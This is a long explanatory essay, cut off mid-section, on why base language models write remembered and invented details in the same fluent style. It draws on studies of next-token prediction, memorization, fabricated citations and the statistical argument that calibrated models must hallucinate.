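# Why base language models write true and invented content in the same way, with nothing to mark the difference

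## What a base model learns and how it writes a document

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it continues the text and can produce a complete news report, encyclopedia entry or court ruling. Some details in such a document are true because the model retained them from its training text, while others are invented. Both appear in the same style, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the text alone.

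*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes how language models are usually trained. In pretraining, the model receives the first part of a book, a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread and learns to predict what comes next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. In post-training, developers then feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its parameters so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely. Few people use a base model directly, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all been post-trained. Much of the published evidence on invented content also comes from post-trained models, so it matters which kind of model the researchers tested for each result.

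### Tokens, corpus and loss

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a convenient example because OpenAI published its design along with long samples of its output. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as "trained simply to predict the next word". GPT-2 is tiny by the standards of 2026, but its training objective is still in use. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on reducing factual errors during pretraining, calls next-token prediction the predominant objective for models that write text in sequence.

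A base model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Frequent words have their own token, while rare words break into smaller pieces, down to single bytes if necessary. The model can therefore assign a probability to any string of characters, and can spell out an invented surname as readily as a real one.

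Radford and colleagues built the corpus from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. They kept pages whose links had received at least three points of "karma" from other users, a score they treated as a rough sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. After removing duplicates, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The karma threshold selected for readability and appeal, and nothing in the corpus labeled sentences as true or false.

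Training then consists of one exercise, repeated at every position in every document. The model takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training program compares that forecast with the token that really came next. The training loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

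Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens of the document and $p$ is the model's probability. A probability of 1 for the real token adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training makes small changes to the parameters that lower the average loss. The world affects this loss only through which token the author typed next.

### A worked example

Suppose a document about a little-known painter from Yorkshire so far ends with the words "She was born in". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each town name is a single token and the model divides all its probability among four towns.

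| Town | Model's probability | Loss if this is the real next token | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| York | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Hull | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Whitby | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

If biographies like this one really continue with Leeds 40% of the time, York 30%, and so on down the table, the average loss is 1.28. A model that put 0.97 on Leeds and 0.01 on each of the other towns would average 2.78, since its loss would be 4.61 whenever the word was York, Hull or Whitby. So when the text so far doesn't determine the next word, training pushes the model to spread its probability over the possible words. *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay by the pseudonymous AI researcher janus, makes the same point in general terms.

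To write text, a program runs the same model and draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. If the random number is 0.83, it falls in Hull's range, so the program adds that word and the text becomes "She was born in Hull". The program then runs the model on the longer text, draws another token, and repeats this until the document ends.

Suppose the painter actually came from Leeds. The sentence would then be true in four runs out of ten and false in six, though the model follows the same procedure every time. The text doesn't show that "Hull" had a probability of 0.20. Once "Hull" is written, the model uses it as context in the same way as words a person typed, so later details tend to fit the invented birthplace. For example, a father in the fishing trade is more probable after "Hull" than after "Leeds".

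A program can also take the most probable token every time. It would then write Leeds, which is right for this painter, but it would also write Leeds for every other painter with the same thin record and be wrong six times in ten. The published GPT-2 samples were generated with a compromise, in which each token is drawn from only the forty most probable. This excludes very improbable tokens, but Hull is still among the forty, so the program can still write it.

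### Where truth enters the loss

A base model still learns a great deal of true information, because that information helps it predict text. Most documents that name the capital of France give Paris, so a model that assigns Paris a high probability in the right place has a lower loss. Marks and colleagues use the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue well only if it has learned the method of long multiplication. Experiments can separate learning true information because it helps predict text from preferring truth for its own sake.

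Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability each model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, while the three smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

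An error that follows a rule is as easy to predict as a correct answer, so the loss gives the model no reason to favour either. The result has limits. The main models are very small, the subject is school mathematics, and for one false rule of a different construction, the models did favour the correct solution, with 55.6%. Krestnikov also hoped to show that the preference arises because true answers compress better, but the two experiments he designed to show this did not, so the mechanism is unconfirmed. The pattern of behaviour is still what one would expect from an objective with no separate term for truth.

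Truth can also help prediction indirectly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. In a corpus of news articles in which annotators had labelled every event mentioned, they found that about 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and that two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence offers only modest support for the idea, because the labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, and an article can report a cancelled summit without making any false claim.

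Their mathematical argument is firmer. Take training examples that hold two statements each, where with probability $\rho$ both are true and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first statement which case it is in can predict the second one better, and with many possible answers the saving in loss approaches

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

That is one bit when half the examples are false, about 0.08 bits when 1% are, and zero when all are true. So tracking whether a document is truthful can improve a base model's predictions. But after a false first statement, the improvement comes from no longer predicting that the next one will be true. A model that detects falsehoods in a document may therefore continue it with more of them.

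### The model as a simulator of documents

*Simulators* proposes a general description that fits these results: a base model is a simulator, which takes the beginning of a document and produces a likely continuation. When janus wrote the essay, researchers tended to think of a powerful AI system as either an agent with goals or an oracle that answers questions, and to test language models as though they were oracles. But a base model was, in janus's phrase, "not optimized to be correct but rather realistic", and a realistic imitation of human writers includes their mistakes, novels and forum posts.

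On this view, the prompt is evidence of what kind of document is under way, and the model writes a continuation that fits. Given a single question, it may write an answer or four more questions, because a page that opens with a question is sometimes a quiz sheet. If the prompt lists questions with correct answers and ends with an unanswered one, a correct answer becomes the likely continuation. Researchers used this method to get usable answers from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of AI assistants, applied the same principle in reverse, inferring the kind of speaker from the completion. Base models have no training in chat formats or turn-taking, so the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and sorted the completions into categories such as therapist and life coach.

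janus separates the simulator from what it simulates by an analogy with physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course material, although those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. In the same way, a false statement in a generated article belongs in the first place to the article and its implied author. The network that produced it would have produced a different author from a different opening.

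Some reservations about the simulator view come from janus. The view holds only to the extent that training produces a network that does nothing but predict, and a prompt leaves most of the circumstances behind a document open. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author with a large cast of characters, and they extend the idea to assistants by seeing post-training as refining one particular character. They are unsure how complete this account is, because an assistant might also have sources of agency outside the character. That uncertainty mostly concerns models after post-training. For a base model, the simulator view stays close to the mathematics, since the sampling program literally conditions a probability distribution on a prompt.

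The appendix to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* includes an example of such a continuation, which was not selected from a larger batch. The prompt came from a web article on the monuments of Muslim Spain and ended with the section heading "Reconquista and Imperial era". GPT-2 continued in the style of a reference work. It correctly dated Saladin's conquest of Jerusalem to 1187, but in the same sentence it credited "Ferdinand IX" with a victory at the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189. No Ferdinand IX ever ruled in Spain, and the famous battles of Poitiers took place in 732 and 1356. GPT-2 later gave the correct end date for the Reconquista, 1492, but a start date of 1229, some five centuries too late. The correct and invented details all have the form expected in that genre, such as a ruler with a number or a battle with a month.

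In a better-known sample from the same appendix, the prompt had no true continuation. The researchers wrote two sentences of a news report about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In the best of ten attempts, GPT-2 continued the report with Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, who climbs a peak, finds the herd and speaks to the press. Science reporting has a standard format, with a named expert, an institution and a quoted remark, and the model invented details to fit it.

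### Why the prose carries no marker

A marker is any reliable difference between true and invented output that somebody could use to tell them apart. Older language models had a crude one. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, never had much of a reputation for inventing facts because they mostly produced gibberish that nobody would believe. When GPT-2 models of different sizes continued the same passage about Spain, the smallest wrote about a Spanish Empire in the ninth century BC and a King Alfred II of Sweden, which most readers would recognize as false. The largest wrote about a Ferdinand IX, and a reader would have to know the kings of Castile to notice the error.

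Even the largest model still made some mistakes. In one sample, unicorns are named for their distinctive horn but have four horns in the next sentence. In another, an army captain is born in 1829 "during the Revolution". Contradictions like these show only that something nearby is wrong. An invention that is consistent with the surrounding text gives no such sign, and a better predictor produces consistent inventions more often. When Marks and colleagues later showed a continuation by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few sentences about office rivalry, they put the model's words in bold to separate them from the human opening.

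A model could stop and say that it does not know, but published documents seldom contain such admissions. A biographer who cannot find a birthplace leaves the sentence out or looks further, and the reader sees only the finished text. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to write "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contain no such retractions. In the example of the painter, nearly every biography that contains the words "She was born in" follows them with a town, so the model assigns high probability to towns.

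A base model reproduces the hedges found in published text, but they don't reliably distinguish its true statements from its invented ones. A historian writes "around 1340" or "reportedly" to reflect what the sources could establish, and a reference work states a date flatly because somebody looked it up. A base model that imitates the reference work states a date just as flatly without looking it up. One that imitates a cautious review article puts "may" and "suggests" around findings it could reproduce accurately. Hedging and accuracy may be loosely connected, since authors hedge more on obscure subjects and models store less about them. The connection is far too weak to mark invented content, and a change of genre in the prompt is enough to disrupt it.

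A base model can even switch from memorized text to new text without any visible sign of the change. GPT-2's training data contained the Gettysburg Address about forty times. Given the first sentence and a half, the model reproduced the speech when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled instead, it copied the speech for a while and then departed from Lincoln's wording, typically within 100 to 200 tokens, "albeit in a similar style".

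### Fabrication, lying, error and fiction

A fabrication is a specific, plausible detail or document that a model has produced and that corresponds to nothing real. Ferdinand IX and Dr. Pérez are both fabrications. Most of the literature uses the wider term "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with post-training, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though there is only one. They count this as a hallucination, but it is an ordinary counting error that anyone can detect by looking at the word. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its corpus has also made an ordinary error, and a critic can trace that error to a source, which is impossible with a fabrication because it has none.

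Inventing a detail is different from lying, which usually means asserting something you believe is false in order to deceive. Kalai and Vempala mention a looser usage, in which a model lies when its output disagrees with its training data, but this leaves out the intention to deceive, which is what people care about. The program that sampled Hull for the painter did so from a probability distribution in which no town was certain, and it would have sampled Leeds in the same way. A base model can write a document in which a character lies, such as a very good swindler's letter, but the lie is then the character's and not the model's.

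Fiction is closer in content, since a novelist also makes up names and dates. But publishers and bookshops present a novel as fiction, and writer and reader both understand that its events did not happen. A base model's continuation comes with no such label or shared understanding. If the prompt looks like a newspaper article, so does the output, and anyone who forwards it has to add the warning that it may be invented.

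The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, whereas a liar must keep track of the truth to avoid it. This concept comes closest to describing the training objective, which counts a false token that an author typed exactly as much as a true one. But Frankfurt's speaker wants to make an impression and hides the indifference, and nothing in next-token prediction corresponds to that wish. The indifference is also incomplete. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model can lower its loss by tracking truth where truth helps predict the next words.

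### Karpathy's remark and a statistical reply

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and founding member of OpenAI, called language models "dream machines" and said that hallucination is, in a sense, all they do. In his account, a prompt starts the dream, and the model's hazy memory of its training documents usually takes it somewhere useful. People call the result a hallucination only when it is factually wrong. This describes the process correctly, since Leeds and Hull came from the same draw from the same table.

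Word-by-word generation does not fully explain the errors. In a passage of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* headed "Not merely autocomplete", Kalai and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They grant that it is tempting to blame the procedure, since a model can write "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have to supply a date. Kalai and Vempala make the point in terms of the training loss. The logarithm of a document's probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so training on whole documents and training on next tokens are the same objective. In their account, errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, regardless of how the program generates it.

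Both papers qualify this by noting that it ignores how much computation is needed. Writing a book in a single pass is much harder than writing it with drafts. A real network has limited computation per token and may well produce an opening that it cannot complete truthfully, so the procedure itself can add errors.

Kalai and colleagues explain which errors a base model tends to make by comparing text generation with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn from examples, so "Greatings" is easy to reject. Birthdays have no such pattern. Nothing about a person's name or career gives the day, so a model that has not stored the date can do no better than spread its probability over the calendar. From the difficulty of this sorting task, they derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate. The view that everything a model writes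 is a dream in the same sense gives no reason to expect GPT-2 to spell "Granada" correctly but get the number in a king's name wrong. Although the model writes everything by the same process, its error rate varies with the content, so something outside the prose could still mark the difference between true and invented content.

### Calibration and the places to look

Calibration is agreement between stated or implied probabilities and actual frequencies. The standard example, which Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration alone is of limited use. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

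If the model in the table were calibrated, towns with a probability of 0.20 would be correct about one time in five. A calibrated model can still regularly invent birthplaces. If the four probabilities match the real frequencies exactly and the program samples from them, the town it writes is correct only 30% of the time ($0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2$).

Calibration is harder to apply to whole claims, because the same fact can be stated in many ways. A model divides the probability of one claim among strings such as "born in Hull", "a native of Hull" and "Hull-born", so the probability of a single token is not the probability that the claim is true. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration over the pieces of information in a text rather than its wording.

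A marker could be in the text, the model's probabilities, or its internal activations. Readers have only the text, and fluent invention leaves no reliable trace in it. Sampling discarded the 0.20 probability of "Hull", but a program with access to the model can recover it, and a low probability, or probability spread across many words, might indicate a guess. The internal activations are the long lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to each prediction. They could hold information about truth that can't be read from the text or the final probabilities.

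## How remembered and invented details end up in the same sentence

A model produces remembered and invented details in the same way, by sampling each next token from a probability distribution, and only the shape of the distribution differs. For the little-known Yorkshire painter, the model spread its probability over four towns, leaving about 1.85 bits of uncertainty. If she had been famous and thousands of pages had listed Leeds as her birthplace, the model might have put 0.97 on Leeds and 0.01 on each of the other towns, leaving about 0.24 bits. Sampling would then almost always give the true answer, and people would say the model remembered it.

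The model draws each detail in a sentence from a separate probability distribution. Suppose it continues a painter's biography with "She was born in Hull in 1874 and trained at the Slade School of Fine Art". The year comes from a flat distribution, because the preceding text hardly narrows it down. After "the Slade School of Fine", the word "Art" is close to certain, because that name appears in many biographies. The school is real and its name is correct, but the claim that she studied there is as much a guess as the year.

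A correct completion can also come from general patterns, without any stored copy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a small open base model. The researchers picked 1,000 sequences that a checkpoint could complete word for word, removed every exact occurrence from the training data, and trained a second model on the remaining data. The second model still completed a significant share of them. Some of the sequences were boilerplate, which a model can rebuild from similar text.

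### Repetition and model size

A model memorizes a piece of training text when it stores the text in its parameters and can reproduce it. In the early 2020s, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from models and found that larger models memorize more, and that a sequence is more likely to come out the more often it occurs in the corpus. GPT-2's recitation of the Gettysburg Address, which appeared about forty times in its training data, fits both findings. But in a finished model, it is hard to tell whether a sentence comes out because it was repeated in training or because it is easy to predict.

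Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by training their own base models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They inserted extra passages into the training text and chose at random how often each one appeared, from 0 to 256 times. The larger models memorized passages after fewer copies. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized passages less well than one trained on 100 billion.

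Some of the inserted passages were short biographies, with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could almost always pick a missing detail from a list of candidates when given the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Results also differed for occupations, email addresses and identification numbers compared with the other details. A base model can therefore retain one fact from a document but not another, which is enough for it to write a sentence that is only partly true.

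The number of copies a model needs to memorize a text depends on how memorization is measured. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on word-for-word reproduction and conclude that it requires substantial repetition. Apparent cases of memorization after a single exposure are often reconstructions of templates or common phrases. Yet in the *Hubble* models, one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks. These results are compatible if one exposure makes the right token more likely and many more are needed to concentrate most of the probability on it.

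A fact doesn't have to recur in the same words for a model to learn it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained base models on English Wikipedia after labeling each mention of a person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team". The best predictor of whether a model could complete a fact was the number of passages that mention both its subject and its answer. Counts of either one alone predicted less well, as did page views. The models correctly answered 66% of questions about subjects and answers that often occur together, but only 7.4% of the whole question set, which consists mostly of rare facts. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of Pythia-12B, an open base model, rises with the logarithm of how often an entity occurs, and also with how often the form of its name used in the question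 occurs.

### How much a model can hold

Repetition matters partly because a model can store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small models on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

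The figure depends on the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found about 2 bits per parameter with synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found roughly 0.8 with random labels. Even at the highest figure, a model can hold only a small fraction of a modern corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text.

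A model can still predict most of that text well, because much of it follows patterns that need storing only once, but it has to store each arbitrary detail separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. Even if the model can narrow the year to the last five centuries, about 9 bits remain, and it can't work them out by reasoning. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models stored specifics until their capacity was full and then replaced some of them with reusable patterns. A model therefore learns the form of a biography thoroughly but holds the details of relatively few lives.

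Li describes this as a frequency cutoff, with each model storing the facts more common than its cutoff and lacking the rest. He tested open models with known parameter counts, most of them post-trained, on 1,400 questions graded by obscurity. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Across 100 models released from September 2023 to June 2026, release date made no detectable difference to accuracy at a given size, although reasoning ability improved quickly. Better training methods have apparently not enabled models of the same size to store more facts.

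For years Li has also asked new models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at his university whose challenges have idiosyncratic Chinese titles. In May 2024 GPT-4o was right that the contest exists but made up the challenge names. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. Both models are post-trained and they come from different companies, so this is an anecdote and not a controlled comparison. It does show that one model can give invented titles at the same point in an answer where another gives real ones.

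### When facts and inventions appear in training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models only on synthetic biographies so they could follow learning from the start. Each imaginary person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the models on sentence templates that had not been used for that person in training, so repeating a stored sentence would not help. They then compared the loss on the attribute words with the lowest loss possible using only the overall frequency of each attribute value, such as each birthplace, and no information about individuals.

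Learning went through three phases. The models quickly picked up the overall frequencies, and their loss reached the comparison value. The loss then stayed there, for longer when the data included more people. Finally, the models began to link names to attributes. During the middle phase, a model can write a complete biography with a suitable value in every slot, but the values are right only by chance.

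In the third phase, as the models began to learn individuals, they also began to put too much probability on particular wrong answers for names that were not in the training data. Until then, they had roughly followed the overall frequencies, which is the ideal response to an unfamiliar name. A plausible reason for the change is that the network had learned to turn a name into a set of attributes, and this computation produces something for any name, whether or not anything is stored under it. Some inventions therefore come from distributions that are sharper than they should be, rather than from flat ones. Still, Zucchet and colleagues found that confidence was lower for unseen people than for people in the training data.

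These biographies are much tidier than the web, and on real text the timing is less clear. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked memorized sequences through the training of the Pythia base models and found that a lot of the memorization happens early. But when Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer held them. Passages inserted during the last quarter were the easiest to extract. One possible explanation for both findings is that a model can learn a sequence early but forgets it unless the sequence keeps appearing.

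Gottesman and colleagues found that models gained and lost facts throughout training. Between checkpoints, their largest model lost about 5% of the facts that had just appeared more than a thousand times and gained about 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. Frequency affects how likely a model is to know a fact but doesn't determine whether it will. According to Biderman and colleagues, nobody can yet predict, without training a large model, which sequences it will memorize.

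### What fills the gap

When a model lacks a detail, it still has to produce some token, and what it produces changes with its size and training. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied this in several families of open models, both base and post-trained. They wrote 95 trivia questions, each with at most 15 correct answers, and set each one up as a list of 25 items. One was a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five. In most of the experiments the program always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

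The smallest Pythia models mostly repeated items they had already written. Larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but also invented more. The same shift occurred within a single training run. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mainly repeated itself, and later checkpoints increasingly produced new items, some true and some not. Ivgi and colleagues place degenerate text, in which a model keeps restating the same thing with small variations, between repetition and invention. Post-trained versions invented more than their base models.

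In another experiment, the researchers replaced the subjects of 100 questions with made-up names, such as that of a nonexistent manga artist, so no true answer was possible. Invented answers made up about 15% of the output for Pythia models below a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones, and none of the models declined to answer. The format is partly responsible for the inventions, since the likely continuation under a heading for a list of 25 items is another item. But the models still invented answers even when shown examples of how to abstain.

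Within one list, the models tended to give true items first, then invented ones, and only then to repeat themselves. A reader who checks the first few entries and finds them correct would therefore trust the rest too much. More random sampling replaced repetition, which anybody can see, with more inventions, which are harder to spot. It also reduced the number of correct answers.

Academic references show the same progression on a larger scale. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to school dropout in rural areas. They checked 8,913 of the references with an automated service that the lead author had co-founded. His colleagues tested the service against human reviewers without using his ratings. In that test, it never passed an invented reference as real, though it failed to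 recognize some real ones.

At the bottom of the range, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B, a somewhat larger model, used "Smith" as a first author in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was filling in a common surname rather than recalling a particular researcher.

Larger models gave much more accurate references. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 30% of references were fully verified and 42% were not verified at all. The shares were 63% and 18% for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 72% and 13% for the base version of the 405-billion-parameter model. The remaining references included real papers with some details wrong. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper recalled by the 8-billion-parameter model had 2,419 citations, compared with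 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model.

### GPT-4.1 and a hundred references

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked which parts of individual references were correct. He used GPT-4.1, a post-trained OpenAI model, without access to search. For each of twenty computer science topics, he asked for five recent papers with authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, and told the model to leave uncertain fields empty. He looked up all 100 results by hand.

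Only 15 references were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had something wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The second group might be so large because a reference has several details, and any of them can be wrong. If a reference has five details whose chances of being right are 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only 6% of the time, even though the first two usually are.

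Niimi measured how closely 81 of the generated references to real papers resembled the real records, using a similarity score where 1 means a match. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. On his fitted line, ten times as many citations add about 0.2 to the score. He estimated that the model begins to move from made-up details to recalled ones at around 90 citations, and that it reproduces references almost word for word above roughly 1,200.

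The upper threshold is only approximate. Niimi took it from the lowest citation count in a cluster of near-perfect references, so it rests on a single paper with 1,248 citations. On his fitted line, a paper with that many citations scores only about 0.76, and the model gave the wrong year, journal and pages for one with over 12,000. Both thresholds concern the accuracy of references to real papers. They don't measure how likely the model is to invent a whole paper, since an invented paper has no citations to count.

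Among the 68 partly wrong references, some fields became reliable at lower citation counts than others. Titles and first authors improved steadily from fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained erratic even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to titles and lead authors appearing in blog posts, lecture notes and discussions, while volume numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. Some details of a single paper are therefore common in the corpus, and others are rare.

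The year was an exception, with almost no correlation with citation count (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a year from the period when the topic was most active. His prompt may be a simpler explanation, because he asked for recent papers and supplied a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty references he analyzes in detail are dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

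Niimi's sample is small, with one hundred references from one model in one field. The study also uses citation counts as a proxy for how often each reference occurs in the training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can measure. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, sixteen months after the model's training data ends, so they include citations the model could not have seen. The general pattern does not depend on this study alone, because the *Hubble* base models also retained some details of a document and not others, and in that study the researchers controlled the repetition themselves.

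### Two references, field by field

Niimi's paper opens with an example from outside its sample. He asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently and often they buy and how much they spend. One of the papers it listed does not exist, although several parts of its citation are real.

| Field | GPT-4.1's reference | Nearest real source |
|---|---|---|
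| First two authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 paper on product design |
| Other authors | R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | None identified |
| Year | 2010 | None |
| Start of title | "RFM and CLV: Using" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
| Rest of title | "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | None; the real title continues with "iso-value curves" |
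| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
| Volume, issue and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None |

Next-token prediction accounts for the result without the model having to cut up real references and paste the pieces together. Chitturi and Raghunathan have published together, so the second surname is a likely continuation of the first, and the wrong initials suggest that the model had learned only the surnames. "RFM and CLV: Using" matches the start of a well-known title, which continues with "iso-value curves". That phrase is rare, while papers about using customer data are very common in marketing, so the model produced the more ordinary continuation. After that, there was no real title left to follow, and the model completed the phrase in the style of the field.

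The second example belongs to the 68 partly wrong references. It names a real paper about a neural network design called Mega.

| Field | GPT-4.1's reference | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention | The same |
| First author | X. Ma | The same |
| Co-authors | J. Xu, Y. Sun, Y. He, J. Lin | C. Zhou, X. Kong, J. He, L. Gui, G. Neubig, J. May, L. Zettlemoyer |
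| Year | 2022 | 2022 |
| Venue | International Conference on Machine Learning | A preprint |
| Volume and pages | 162, 15369–15384 | None |

A search for the title finds the paper at once, which makes this reference harder to catch than the one on RFM analysis. Its similarity score was 0.798, even though the co-authors, venue, volume and pages are all wrong. Volume 162 does hold the conference's 2022 proceedings, so after writing the wrong venue, the model gave the right volume for it. The invented co-authors have surnames that are common in the field, and one of them, He, shares a surname with a real co-author but has a different initial.

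Models sometimes invent details even when citing famous papers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, the latter in *Communications of the ACM*, and both are very widely cited. GPT-4.1 produced a reference to a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with most of the right authors and the journal of the 2020 paper. The subtitle belongs to a well-known 2013 article on representation learning by Yoshua Bengio, one of Goodfellow's co-authors. The model dated the invented paper 2023 and placed it in volume 66 of the journal. That volume matches the invented date, since the 2020 paper is in volume 63 and the journal publishes one volume a year.

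Niimi calls this memory interference and compares it to a type of neural network in which similar stored patterns can merge into a blend that matches none of them. He presents this as an analogy, not a demonstrated mechanism. The error differs from those in the RFM reference, where the model seems to have lacked the details. Here the training data probably contained every part many times, and several strong memories led to competing continuations at the same points in the text.

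## Why good prediction of text brings some invention with it

Some causes of invention look fixable, because a larger model holds more details and better storage might keep similar papers from blending together. Kalai and Vempala asked whether models would still invent facts without any such defects. They considered models with unlimited memory, trained on error-free documents in a world that never changes. They proved that a model that predicts such text well still invents facts of certain kinds, and that a simple count over the training data gives a minimum rate of invention.

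### A sentence about lunch

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People post many sentences like this, so a language model that predicts text well gives them a fair share of its probability. This kind of prediction is useful in a phone keyboard, which can suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But when the model writes such a sentence itself, it picks a name, a dish, a restaurant and a day, each plausible given the words before it, and the result is almost certainly false.

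To predict text well, the model must give some probability to lunch reports it has never seen, because people will keep publishing reports of lunches that are absent from its training data. If it treated those reports as nearly impossible, it would predict them badly. Nothing in the corpus shows what a stranger ate on a given day, so the model can't single out the true reports, and nearly all of the probability it gives to unseen lunches goes to ones that never happened.

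Kalai and Vempala call facts like these arbitrary. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from a rule a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason to get them wrong.

### Counting what appears once

The probability the model has to reserve depends on what share of future text will state facts missing from the training data. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

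Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 200 birds, and 30 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is 30/200, or 15%. This is because if a randomly chosen record had come last, its species would have been new only if no other record was of the same species, which is true of 30 of the 200.

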